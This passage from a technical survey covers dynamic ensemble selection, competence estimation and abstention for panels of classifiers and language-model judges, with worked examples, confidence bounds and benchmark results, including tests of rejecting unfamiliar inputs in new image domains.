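competence(x) = Σ C(xₖ) exp(−d²) / Σ exp(−d²).

An item at distance 0 has a weight of 1, one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.018. The method keeps members that score better than random guessing.

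META-DES trains a second model to judge competence instead of using a fixed formula. Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues (2018), in *META-DES*, gave this model 21 numbers about each pair of pool member and input:

- whether the member is right on each of the seven neighbours (7 numbers);
- the probability it gave the correct class of each neighbour (7);
- its overall local accuracy (1);
- whether it is right on each of the five labelled items whose pattern of outputs across the pool is most similar (5);
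- its confidence on the new input (1).

The second model, a small neural network, learns to predict from these numbers whether the member is right. It trains only on items where agreement in the pool is below 70%, since selection matters most there. The system then takes a majority vote among the members that the network labels competent. With 200 labelled items and 100 classifiers, the network has up to 20,000 training examples. However, these come from only 200 different inputs, and a pool of three judges would provide at most 600 examples.

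*DESlib* (Cruz, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) provides open-source implementations of several dynamic selection methods, so trying them takes little programming. The methods sometimes give different verdicts, as a small example shows.

### Seven neighbours and three judges

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an answer should pass. The overseer takes the answer's seven neighbours from the selection set, ordered here from nearest to farthest, and three judges have given verdicts on all of them.

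| Neighbour | Correct verdict | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 7 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| **Right** | | **7 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **4 of 7** |
| **New answer** | unknown | fail | pass | pass |

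Judge C passes everything, so it is right on exactly the four neighbours that deserve to pass. On the new answer, A disagrees with B and C. The simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Estimates and selection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall local accuracy | A 7/7, B 6/7, C 4/7; selects A | fail |
| Local class accuracy, Woods's version | A 3/3, B 4/5, C 4/7; selects A | fail |
| Local class accuracy, later version | A 3/3, B 4/4, C 4/4; a three-way tie | pass, if the most common verdict breaks the tie |
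| Multiple classifier behaviour, exact match among the seven | only neighbour 3 has the same pattern; selects A | fail |
| KNORA-Eliminate | keeps only A | fail |
| KNORA-Union | 7 votes to fail, 10 to pass | pass |
| DES-P, one vote each | keeps all three | pass |

The best judge is outvoted under KNORA-Union and DES-P because both rules keep the two weaker ones. Weighting the DES-P votes by each judge's margin over guessing would reverse the result, with 0.50 for "fail" and 0.36 + 0.07 = 0.43 for "pass". Removing judge C would reverse the KNORA-Union result, with 7 votes for "fail" and 6 for "pass". Cruz, Souza and colleagues describe a filter, FIRE-DES, that does this. When the neighbours include more than one class, it drops any member that does not correctly classify both neighbours in at least one pair from different classes.

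The result depends on the labels as well as the selection rule. If neighbour 3 was labelled a fail by mistake, B is right on all seven neighbours and A on six, so KNORA-Eliminate would select B and pass the new answer.

### How much seven neighbours can support

Judge A's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the seven neighbours are independent draws from inputs like the new one. A judge with competence r is then right on all seven with probability r⁷, which equals 5% when

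r = 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65.

At 95% confidence, seven correct out of seven therefore shows only that accuracy is above about 65%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section, used here as a lower limit on accuracy instead of an upper limit on errors. The limit falls to 48% for six out of seven, which doesn't rule out random guessing, and to 23% for four out of seven.

Rules that use fewer neighbours have even less evidence. Local class accuracy rated A on the three neighbours to which A gave a failing verdict. A was right on all three, which supports an accuracy above 37%. Multiple classifier behaviour selected A based on one neighbour, and one correct verdict out of one supports only an accuracy above 5%.

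The 65% limit is also valid only if the overseer chose judge A before looking at the results. If the overseer picks the best of three judges after seeing their results, a Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to about 56%. The problem is worse in large pools. The classifier experiments by Cruz and co-authors typically use pools of 100 members and seven neighbours. If all 100 members guessed independently between two classes, the chance that at least one would be right on all seven neighbours is 1 − (1 − 1/128)^100, or about 54%. Real members are better than guessing and far from independent, but the highest local accuracy in a large pool still tends to overstate the selected member's competence.

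More neighbours would help if all were equally relevant. It takes 29 neighbours without an error to support an accuracy above 90%, and 59 to support one above 95%. But if a selection set of 1,000 items covers 50 topics evenly, each topic has only 20 items, so the 59 nearest neighbours must include other topics. In Woods's tests, five or ten neighbours generally worked better than larger neighbourhoods. That is a reasonable number for choosing between classifiers, because finding the better of two very different judges takes much less evidence than showing that either is right 95% of the time.

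### The best member may not be good enough

Most selection rules measure relative competence, how a member compares with the rest of the pool. Researchers designed these rules for systems that must classify every input, where it makes sense to choose the best available member even if it is poor. But an overseer deciding whether to accept a verdict needs an estimate of absolute competence, the probability that the verdict is right.

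Suppose three judges are right on three, two and one of a new input's seven neighbours. Even the best judge does worse than guessing, and an overseer seeing this would probably escalate. Overall local accuracy still selects the judge that got three right, and KNORA-Union lets all three vote. KNORA-Eliminate drops the most distant neighbours until at least one judge is right on all that remain, which may be only one or two items. If no judge is right on even the nearest neighbour, it uses the whole pool of judges.

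Some selection rules require a minimum level of competence. Woloszynski, Kurzynski and colleagues (2012), in *A measure of competence based on random classification for dynamic ensemble selection*, keep only members that perform better than a random classifier, as do DES-P and the randomized reference classifier. Krysmann and Kurzyński (2012), in *On New Methods of Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on Randomized Reference Classifier*, use a dynamic competence threshold. The rejection threshold in multiple classifier behaviour is a minimum local accuracy that the user can set as high as necessary.

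Beating random guessing is a low bar for an overseer, and seven neighbours are too few to show reliably whether a judge clears it. A judge that chooses between two verdicts by coin toss has a 50% chance of being right on at least four of the seven, which is enough for DES-P to keep it.

When every judge falls below the floor, and so looks worse than guessing, DES-P uses the entire pool. Giacinto and colleagues' algorithm uses a rejection threshold to remove judges, but has no step for when none remain. Abstaining would be natural in either case.

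A competence floor also matters when all the judges agree, because they can all be wrong. Woods's system skips the calculation in that case, since selection can't change a unanimous verdict, but a system that may abstain should still estimate competence.

### Adding abstention

An overseer can add a second test after the selection so that the rule may abstain. For example, the system might accept the selected judge's verdict only if that judge is right on all seven neighbours and the seventh neighbour lies within a set distance. The distance limit is necessary because every input has seven nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If the selection set is entirely in English, an answer in Welsh will still get seven English neighbours. The randomized reference classifier hides the same problem because it divides by the total weight, which gives an ordinary-looking average even when every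 labelled item is far away.

Even a perfect record on seven neighbours falls far short of establishing the 95% competence needed in the earlier example of Chow's rule, so an overseer should not read local accuracy on so few neighbours as a probability of being right. The overseer can instead treat the whole procedure as one evaluator and certify its selective error rate as in the previous section. The calibration set has to be separate from the selection set, because otherwise a calibration item could be its own nearest neighbour. The overseer also has to fix the pool, the distance measure, the number of neighbours, the selection rule and the test for accepting a verdict before looking at the calibration results. The certificate then accounts for the tendency to select lucky judges, because the calibration items go through the same selection as new inputs, but the certified error rate is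 still an average over accepted inputs.

With seven neighbours, local accuracy can also take only eight values, from 0/7 to 7/7. If accepting verdicts only at 7/7 still gives too many errors, the overseer cannot raise the threshold any further and has to use more neighbours, weight them by distance or add another criterion.

### Choosing an embedding, a distance and a selection set

Classifier datasets usually come with a short list of numerical features. To apply the method to judges, an overseer first has to turn text into numbers with an embedding, a model that represents each text as a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar topics and wording usually end up close together, even when they differ greatly in difficulty. If one number in a famous puzzle is changed, the nearest neighbours may be seven copies of the original, because the embedding does not capture the change.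 A judge that has memorized the standard solution will be right on all seven, which gives it perfect local accuracy, but wrong on the new puzzle.

The overseer must also decide what to embed. If the embedding covers only the prompt, every pair of responses to that prompt has the same neighbours, whether the worse response contains an obvious mistake or a subtle one. Embedding the responses as well can separate these pairs, but it can also group them by style or length. Another option, used in multiple classifier behaviour, is to compare inputs by their patterns of verdicts, so that inputs are similar if they divide the judges in the same way. This depends less on wording, but the grouping is coarse, since three judges with two possible verdicts can produce only eight patterns.

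In pairwise comparisons with randomly ordered responses, those eight patterns reduce to four. Swapping the responses turns "first, second, second" into "second, first, first", so the pattern shows only whether the judges agree and, if they don't, which one dissents. Local class accuracy is similarly limited in these comparisons. It compares a judge's accuracy when it prefers the first response with its accuracy when it prefers the second, so it can detect a bias towards one position but not a tendency to pass poor work.

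The distance measure determines which differences between answers matter when choosing neighbours. If one feature is an answer's length in words and another is a score from 0 to 1 for how technical it is, ordinary straight-line distance depends almost entirely on length. An easy factual answer and a difficult proof then become neighbours if both are 400 words long. Woods used Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the scale of each feature and for correlations between them. This stops length from dominating because of its units, but it does not make any feature a better guide to difficulty. Scale also affects the weights in the randomized reference classifier, where doubling every distance reduces a weight of 0.37 to 0.018.

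In *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*, Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018) show how noisy labels near an input can lead KNORA-Eliminate to select the wrong classifiers. They recommend filtering out any labelled item whose label differs from the majority of its own neighbours. They also recommend dividing the distance to each labelled item by that item's distance from the nearest item of another class, so that items deep inside a class count as closer than items near a border. Both changes reduce the influence of mislabelled data, but an evaluator's selection set may need its unusual items. The filter can't distinguish a labelling mistake from a correctly labelled trick question surrounded by ordinary ones, and deleting the trick question would remove the only local evidence that a judge gets it wrong.

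The third choice is the selection set. Its labels define what counts as correct, and its contents determine what kinds of neighbours an input can have. Suppose every labelled pair contains a good answer from a strong model and a poor one from a weak model. A new pair with two answers from the strong model may resemble these pairs in topic and wording but be much harder to judge. Changing the embedding or distance measure would not help then, because the selection set contains no comparably difficult pairs.

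An unbalanced selection set can make a useless judge look competent. Cruz, Souza and colleagues warn that regions of competence can become lopsided when one class is much more common. If 90% of the labelled answers deserve to pass and labels are unrelated to position in the embedding, a judge that passes everything is right about all seven neighbours in 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of cases.

Labelled data from a different task are a poor substitute for data from the same task. Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, trained META-DES's second model on one classification problem and used it to select classifiers on another. In all eleven cases, accuracy was lower than with a second model trained on the same problem, and on a set of sonar signals it fell from 80% to 53%. The signs that a classifier is competent evidently do not always hold from one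 problem to another.

An overseer can test the embedding, distance and selection set together on held-out labelled inputs. They group these inputs by how many of the seven neighbours the selected judge got right, then compare the judge's accuracy on the inputs themselves across the groups. If the judge is no more accurate when it got all seven neighbours right than when it got four right, the neighbours contain no useful information about difficulty, and the overseer should change the embedding, distance or selection set before trying a more elaborate selection rule.

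## Benchmark record of dynamic ensemble selection, from classifiers to panels of judges

Most tests of dynamic ensemble selection compare its overall accuracy with that of a fixed ensemble or the best single classifier. They use small datasets of numerical features and pools of deliberately weak classifiers, so their results are a better guide to when selection works than to how much it would help a panel of language-model judges.

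### Results on ordinary classification data

Cruz and colleagues tested META-DES, which trains a second model to judge competence, on 30 datasets, including sonar signals, credit applications and medical records. Each pool had 100 perceptrons, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each perceptron was trained on a different random sample of the training data. The results are averages over 20 random splits.

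META-DES had the highest accuracy on 18 of 30 datasets in a comparison with eight earlier rules, including overall local accuracy and both KNORA rules. One of these wins, on a medical dataset called Weaning, is doubtful because META-DES's accuracy is 87.15% in one of the paper's tables and 79.67% in another. Five of the earlier rules beat the lower figure.

Averaged over all 30 datasets, the single classifier that did best on validation data was right 79.1% of the time, a majority vote of the whole pool 79.5%, and META-DES 82.9%. The gains varied widely between datasets. On an artificial dataset with two curved, banana-shaped classes, the majority vote was 81.4% accurate and META-DES 91.8%. No single straight line separates these classes well, but different lines fit different stretches of the border, so choosing between them locally helps. On a dataset of faults in steel plates, accuracy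 rose only from 67.0% to 67.2%.

Selection rules use labelled neighbours, so a natural baseline is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the neighbours' majority label. In a separate comparison on the same 30 datasets, Cruz and colleagues gave this classifier and 18 selection methods the same amount of labelled data.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| An extended version of META-DES | 83.9% |
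| META-DES | 83.2% |
| DES-P | 82.3% |
| KNORA-Union | 81.7% |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 80.4% |
| Overall local accuracy | 79.9% |
| Majority label of seven neighbours | 77.4% |

Only one of the 18 methods had a lower average than copying the majority label. The selection methods' advantage came entirely from difficult inputs. Cruz and colleagues measured difficulty as the share of an input's seven neighbours whose label differs from its own. When at most two of the seven differed, copying was more accurate than any of the six best selection methods. When five differed, copying was right about 5% of the time, while META-DES and KNORA-Union were right more than half the time. Selection succeeded on such inputs only if the pool had a classifier that could correctly label neighbours from more than one class.

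An overseer can't compute this measure of difficulty, because doing so requires knowing whether the answer deserves to pass. Suppose six of an answer's neighbours deserve to pass and one deserves to fail. The answer's difficulty is 1/7 if it deserves to pass and 6/7 if it deserves to fail, but the neighbourhood looks the same in both cases. Cruz and colleagues propose a system that estimates difficulty from the neighbourhood and uses dynamic selection only where the estimate is high. That could work for evenly divided neighbourhoods, but it would miss an exception surrounded by ordinary cases.

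Copying labels is a strong alternative when judges pass or fail single answers. It is useless in pairwise comparisons with randomly ordered responses, because the labels "first" and "second" are unrelated to the pair's topic or wording.

### The gap to the oracle

Researchers often compare selection rules with an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct member of the pool whenever one exists. In the META-DES experiments, the oracle was right 96.4% of the time on average. META-DES closed about a fifth of the gap between a plain majority vote and the oracle.

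Much of the gap may be impossible to close, even with a better selection rule, because the oracle counts as correct whenever at least one judge is right. If ten judges each toss a coin to decide whether an answer passes, at least one of them is right with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the oracle looks nearly perfect even though no selection rule could do better than 50%. Two judges are enough for a perfect oracle if one always passes answers and the other always fails them. On a two-class dataset of German credit applications, the oracle reached 99.1% and META-DES 75.6%. Some of that difference may come from local competence that META-DES failed to detect, and some comes from luck that no rule could predict, but the oracle score alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

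The average gain of 3.3 points and the "fifth of the gap" are only approximate, because the oracle and majority-vote baselines for six datasets may come from smaller pools. On these datasets, the oracle accuracies that Cruz and colleagues report for pools of 100 match those in their earlier filtering study, which used pools of 10, to the second decimal. The standard deviations and the majority-vote figures match too. An oracle's accuracy should rise with the size of the pool, because each new member is another chance of a correct verdict.

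### Noisy neighbourhoods and rare classes

In the filtering study, Cruz and colleagues ran KNORA-Eliminate with ten perceptrons on nine datasets. It was less accurate than a fixed ensemble on five of them. They traced the weak results to the neighbours used to select classifiers. The method's errors tended to occur near noisy items, because the classifiers that get these items right have probably overfitted to them.

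The study's noise filter and adjusted distance measure significantly improved accuracy on five datasets. The largest gain was on image segments, where accuracy rose from 59.1% to 88.7% when the filter used one neighbour. That gain depended heavily on the number of neighbours, as accuracy was 63.9% with three and 80.5% with five. On a dataset of vehicle outlines, every version of the filter reduced accuracy.

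The evidence is mixed for the study's conclusion that the quality of the neighbourhood limits what selection can achieve. KNORA-Eliminate's accuracy was close to a nearest-neighbour classifier's on most datasets, but it was 9 points higher on the vehicle outlines and 27 points lower on the image segments. Bad neighbours clearly reduce accuracy, but they can't fully explain these results.

Rare classes can distort neighbourhoods too. Cruz and colleagues tested 14 selection schemes on 26 datasets with several classes of unequal size, using pools of 100 decision trees. They balanced the training data and the selection set by generating artificial examples of the rarer classes, usually by interpolating between real ones.

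Choosing several trees for each input worked much better than choosing one. The researchers ranked 15 methods by how well their scores separated each pair of classes. The best method, DES-P, had an average rank of 2.6, while the fixed ensemble had 12.1, about the same as the rules that select a single tree. On two other measures, which depend on the final labels, the single-tree rules ranked below the fixed ensemble. The FIRE-DES filter, which drops classifiers that can't distinguish between neighbours of different classes, brought no consistent benefit, although it had helped on two-class problems.

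For a panel of judges, this is a reason to keep several members instead of relying on the one with the best local record. Balancing the selection set is harder to do for judges than for classifiers. Interpolating between two rows of numbers gives a new row that a decision tree can classify, but the midpoint between the embeddings of two essays isn't an essay that a judge can grade, so an overseer would have to collect or write more examples of the rare kind.

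### Choosing between rules and learning when to reject

No selection rule is best on every dataset, which suggests choosing a rule separately for each input. Cordeiro, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2023) did this in *A post-selection algorithm for improving dynamic ensemble selection methods*, with four rules and a pool of 300 classifiers of three types. Each rule selects a group of classifiers for the input, and the algorithm uses the group whose members agree most, so a group that votes 6 to 1 is chosen over one that votes 4 to 3.

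The method averaged 80.9% accuracy over 20 datasets, compared with 80.5% for DES-P, the best of the four rules, and 80.2% for picking a rule at random. The difference from DES-P was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Once a pool has a reasonable selection rule, choosing more cleverly among rules seems to add little. Internal agreement would also be a risky criterion for language-model judges, because they can share mistakes.

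All of these systems have to classify every input. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network, called a gate, to decide when to reject an ensemble's verdict on a medical image and pass the case to a doctor. They trained the gate on held-out images to predict whether the ensemble was wrong, so it gives an absolute estimate of the probability of error for each input.

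The researchers tested the gate on twelve datasets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans with ensembles of three or five networks. Their main measure averages the selective error rate over all levels of coverage. They report that the gate reduced this measure by an average of 68.2% compared with a threshold on the ensemble's confidence.

The explanation for this gain is less convincing than its size. The gate receives two numbers, which the paper describes as the ensemble's confidence and its internal disagreement. The first is the highest probability in the networks' average prediction, and the second is the entropy of that average, which measures how evenly it is spread over the classes. Neither number can distinguish disagreement from shared uncertainty, because four networks that all put 50% on a tumour have the same average as two that are certain there is a tumour and two that are certain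 there isn't.

With only two possible diagnoses, the highest probability determines the entropy, so both numbers carry the same information. A gate that always trusted more confident predictions more would rank the images exactly as the ensemble's confidence does, and the error measure wouldn't change. Any gain on a yes-or-no diagnosis must come from ranges where higher confidence goes with more errors, or from other differences between the two systems.

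Some of the test sets also appear to be tiny. On one set of head CT scans, every rejection rate is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests 30 test images. With five networks, the gate accepted 93.3% of them and was right on 92.9% of those, or 26 out of 28. Two errors in 28 give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 21% on the error rate for accepted images. Nguyen Hong and colleagues note that the gate depends on the quality of its validation set and can be harmed by distribution shift.

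### Panels of language-model judges

The closest test on automated evaluators comes from Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*. Their method starts with a labelled audit set that every candidate judge has graded. For each pattern of verdicts, such as "A passes, B fails", it predicts the average correct label among audit items with that pattern. It measures error as the mean squared difference between this prediction and the correct label, so always predicting 50% on a yes-or-no question gives an error of 0.25. The value of adding judge j to a panel S is then

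gain(j | S) = error(S) − error(S with j added).

The method adds the judge with the largest gain to the panel and repeats until no gain exceeds a threshold, normally 0.005. It then repeats the search within each category of input. The gains divide the judges into three groups:

- A **complement** reduces the error over all inputs, so the panel always includes it.
- A **specialist** reduces the error enough only in certain categories, and the panel calls it only there.
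- A **copy** adds nothing once the panel has its other members' verdicts, so the method drops it.

A judge's accuracy doesn't determine whether it is a copy or a complement, because an accurate judge can duplicate one already on the panel and a mediocre judge can detect mistakes that the others miss.

Most of the experiments used seven judges: DeepSeek V4 Flash and six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges prefer the response that follows instructions, the best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and the selected panel, which averaged 3.5 judges per input, was right 73.3% of the time. The table compares the errors with those of a trained statistical model that combines all the judges' verdicts.

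| Benchmark | Best single judge | Selected panel (average calls) | All judges, trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.218 | 0.188 (3.5) | 0.180 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.118 | 0.109 (2.3) | 0.107 |
| Reasoning in mathematics answers | 0.235 | 0.214 (2.9) | 0.196 |
| RewardBench | 0.031 | 0.029 (1.8) | 0.020 |
| MATH-500 | 0.073 | 0.068 (1.7) | 0.054 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.232 | 0.232 (1.0) | 0.229 |

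The trained combination of all the judges had the lowest error on all six benchmarks. Selection's main benefit here is fewer calls. On JailbreakBench the selected panel nearly matched the full combination with a third of the calls, but on RewardBench its error was almost 50% higher. An overseer who can run every judge would do better to weight all their verdicts than to choose among them.

The specialists may also contribute less to the LLMBar result than they seem to. When Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.005 to 0.020, the panel shrank to an average of two judges per input and its accuracy rose to 74.4%. At the lower threshold, DeepSeek and Prometheus were both on the general panel in all ten random splits of the data. Pairing these two judges may account for most of the improvement.

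This method chooses judges per category, so every input in a category goes to the same judges, although the predicted probability also depends on their verdicts. On LLMBar, the categories are the benchmark's own labels for ordinary pairs and for several kinds of pair that its designers built to mislead judges. Real inputs don't come with these labels. The JailbreakBench experiment is more realistic because it routes by the output of a safety classifier, which an overseer could run on new inputs. Routing raised accuracy there from 82.6% to 85.3%, but the method found a specialist worth adding for either of the classifier's two categories in fewer than half of the splits.

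The choice of judges is also unstable. Halving the number of labelled examples on LLMBar raised the panel's error only from 0.188 to 0.190, but only about a quarter of the judge assignments that appeared in either plan appeared in both. An overseer can therefore have some confidence in the panel's overall performance without believing that a particular judge specializes in a particular category. A panel chosen on mostly misleading pairs also worked on mostly ordinary ones, but Zhu and colleagues advise against choosing a panel on mostly ordinary pairs and using it on mostly misleading ones.

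### Selecting language models for each question

Other systems select language models to answer questions, so a poor selection leads to a worse answer but does not directly cause a wrong verdict. In *Efficient Dynamic Ensembling for Multiple LLM Experts* (2025), a trained agent reads the question and the current answer, then chooses a model to improve the answer. The process stops when the answer seems satisfactory or after a maximum number of steps. The paper reports better results than earlier ensembles, with about a seventh of the parameters needed to run every model.

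This selection per input can do less work on easy questions than on hard ones. But the agent has to detect a poor answer without access to the right one, so it is itself an automated evaluator of uncertain competence. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also selects models for each query, using one agent to pick the group and another to resolve conflicts between the models' outputs.

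*Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (2025) scores each model by how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The score, meta-d′, comes from psychology and is designed not to depend on the model's accuracy or general level of confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and confident only in its correct answers scores higher than one that is right 90% of the time but equally confident in every answer.

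This is a useful property to measure for an overseer that can abstain, but the score describes a model, not an individual input. The system recalculates it every 50 trials from the latest 100, so it can adapt to distribution shift with a delay. If the data change just after an update, half of the trials used for the next score still come from the old data. The calculation also requires knowing which recent answers were correct, which an overseer often can't determine quickly.

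### Do judges make different mistakes?

Selection can only correct an error if some member of the pool is right. The classifier experiments made this likely by training weak classifiers on different random samples. In the META-DES paper, Cruz and colleagues chose perceptrons partly because weak classifiers make the differences between selection methods easier to see. Language-model judges are much stronger, but they may fail on the same inputs as each other.

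The majority vote in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* was only about one percentage point more accurate than its six judges were on average. If six judges were each 89% accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right 98.9% of the time. Shared mistakes removed about nine tenths of the improvement expected from independent judges.

Zhu and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding four exact copies of one judge to their panel of seven. On LLMBar, the copies raised the error from 0.206 to 0.286 for a jury that weights judges by estimated reliability, which is worse than always predicting 50%. Their own method ignored the copies, because a copy adds no gain once the original is on the panel. They also cite a 2026 audit by Guneet Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, as evidence that a panel can provide much less information than its number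 of judges suggests.

Work on language models in general has found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

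When only two verdicts are possible, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so it is useful to measure how often they are wrong together. If each judge is wrong on 10% of inputs, independent errors would coincide on 1%. If their errors coincide on 6% instead, even an oracle choosing between the judges can't reduce the error rate below 6%. An overseer can count these shared errors on a labelled audit set before paying for a larger panel.

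Even when the judges agree, their low accuracy on an input's labelled neighbours can expose a mistake they all share. The classifier comparisons give little indication of how well this would work, because nearly all of them required a verdict on every input and measured only whether selection improved accuracy.

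## Experiments on rejecting unfamiliar inputs in a new domain

An overseer can estimate an evaluator's competence on a new input by testing it on similar labelled examples, but a new domain may have none. A common substitute is to measure how far each input differs from the model's training data and reject those that differ most. This needs no labels from the new domain, but it assumes that models make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Most tests of that assumption use image classifiers.

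### Five measures of unfamiliarity

Most of the network in an image classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called features. A final layer then turns z into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, …, f_L into probabilities, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_j). Measures of unfamiliarity use the features or the logits and give higher values to less familiar inputs.

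| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | the distance from z to the features of the nearest training example, or of the k-th nearest |
| Mahalanobis distance | the minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), where μ_c is the average of class c's features and Σ is their covariance |
| Reconstruction error | the sum of absolute differences between x and G(z), where G is a second network that tries to rebuild the input from its features |
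| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_c) |
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max p_c |

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 6 give the first class a probability of 98%, and so do logits of 4 and 0. The energy is −10.0 for the first input and −4.0 for the second, and the higher energy marks the second input as less familiar.

Reconstruction error is also flawed because a network discards details that don't help it classify, so even familiar inputs are reconstructed imperfectly. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, Xu, Wang and Fan (2026) found that in eye photographs the error often highlighted blood vessels, although a diagnosis of glaucoma depends on the optic disc and cup. They instead scored images by comparing two reconstructions from different depths of the network. On a second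 set of eye photographs, this score ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 87% of the time, compared with 86% for a single reconstruction, so the second reconstruction added little there. The experiment didn't test whether either score predicts a wrong diagnosis.

### The trust score and ALICE

Two earlier methods tried to estimate competence directly. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compared a classifier's verdict with the positions of labelled training examples. After removing the examples in the sparsest parts of each class, they computed

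trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

If an image lies at distance 2 from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest dog, the verdict "cat" gets a trust score of 3 and the verdict "dog" gets 1/3. Distances of 200 and 600 would give the same scores, so a high trust score doesn't show that an input is familiar.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high enough trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most likely label. This doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where labels are ambiguous. In their experiments, the trust score identified correct verdicts better than the classifier's own confidence did on five small datasets with few features. It gave little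 or no improvement on larger image datasets, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined distances to neighbours with the classifier's output.

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, wanted a probability instead of a ranking. They call a model competent on x if its error is smaller than a tolerance δ with probability greater than ε. When a verdict is simply right or wrong, their ALICE score reduces to

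ALICE(x) = P(x is familiar) × P(predicted class | x, x is familiar).

The first factor is the share of training examples that lie farther from a class than x does, measured by Mahalanobis distance, for whichever class gives the largest share. The second comes from a separate classifier trained on the network's features. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72. The formula assumes that competence on unfamiliar inputs is zero, so an input with a familiarity of 0.1 can't score above 0.1, even if the model is always right about such inputs.

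ALICE beat maximum softmax by a wide margin mainly when the model was poor. On a well-trained image network, its average precision at identifying competent verdicts was 0.978, compared with 0.975 for softmax. On a small network that was right only 12% of the time, the figures were 0.999 and 0.049. The separate classifier probably explains much of the second gap, since it can learn a task that the network has not. An overseer in that position would do better to replace the network's verdicts than to estimate their reliability.

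### Accuracy and coverage in 32 new domains

In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of whether unfamiliarity predicts errors. They used six image datasets, each divided into four to ten domains, such as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For each of 32 tasks, they trained classifiers on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested them on the one left out, which had the same classes. They tested every combination of nine classifiers and nine scores on each task, for a total of 2,592 experiments.

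In this work, the region of competence is the set of inputs whose unfamiliarity is below a threshold. Müller and colleagues consider an unfamiliarity score useful only if accuracy inside the region falls steadily as the threshold rises. For example, a classifier trained without cartoons was right on all nine of the most familiar cartoons and on two of the nine least familiar. With the plain baseline classifier, nearest-neighbour distance and two other scores met this requirement in almost every domain, but a score based on fitting Gaussian clusters to the features failed it in several.

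The researchers couldn't use labels from the new domain to choose a threshold, so they set it to accept 95% of held-out familiar images. The table gives the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of new images rejected. Rejecting images at random would not improve accuracy on average. Reconstruction error here means the error in rebuilding the features from their main directions of variation.

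| Dataset (what changes) | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Reconstruction | Energy | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic style) | 11 / 34% | 1 / 20% | 1 / 22% | 9 / 21% | 7 / 16% |
| OfficeHome (style of picture) | 8 / 18% | 1 / 9% | 0 / 7% | 8 / 18% | 8 / 16% |
| VLCS (photo collection) | 2 / 13% | 0 / 7% | 0 / 12% | 2 / 7% | 2 / 7% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife camera site) | 32 / 63% | 5 / 38% | 1 / 13% | 5 / 15% | 4 / 15% |
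| DomainNet (style of picture) | 4 / 15% | −1 / 8% | −1 / 8% | 2 / 6% | 3 / 6% |
| SVIRO (car interior) | 4 / 72% | 2 / 80% | 0 / 13% | 2 / 33% | 4 / 40% |

Nearest-neighbour distance, energy and maximum softmax raised accuracy on every dataset, while Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error often did no better than chance. Even the better scores sometimes rejected many images for a small gain in accuracy. On SVIRO, nearest-neighbour distance raised accuracy by four percentage points but rejected 72 of every 100 images. If every accepted image was classified correctly, about 68 of the 72 rejected images would have been classified correctly too.

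On the wildlife photographs, nearest-neighbour distance rejected almost two thirds of the images. This raised accuracy on the rest by 32 points, still 8 points below its level in familiar places. Maximum softmax rejected far fewer images but left accuracy 38 points below that level. These differences come partly from the threshold. ViM, a score that combines features with logits, raised accuracy by 28 points by rejecting 59% of the photographs, while the largest logit raised it by 5 points by rejecting 15%. Müller and colleagues found that these two scores offered a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage over the whole range of thresholds, but the same 95% rule made ViM much stricter in the new domain.

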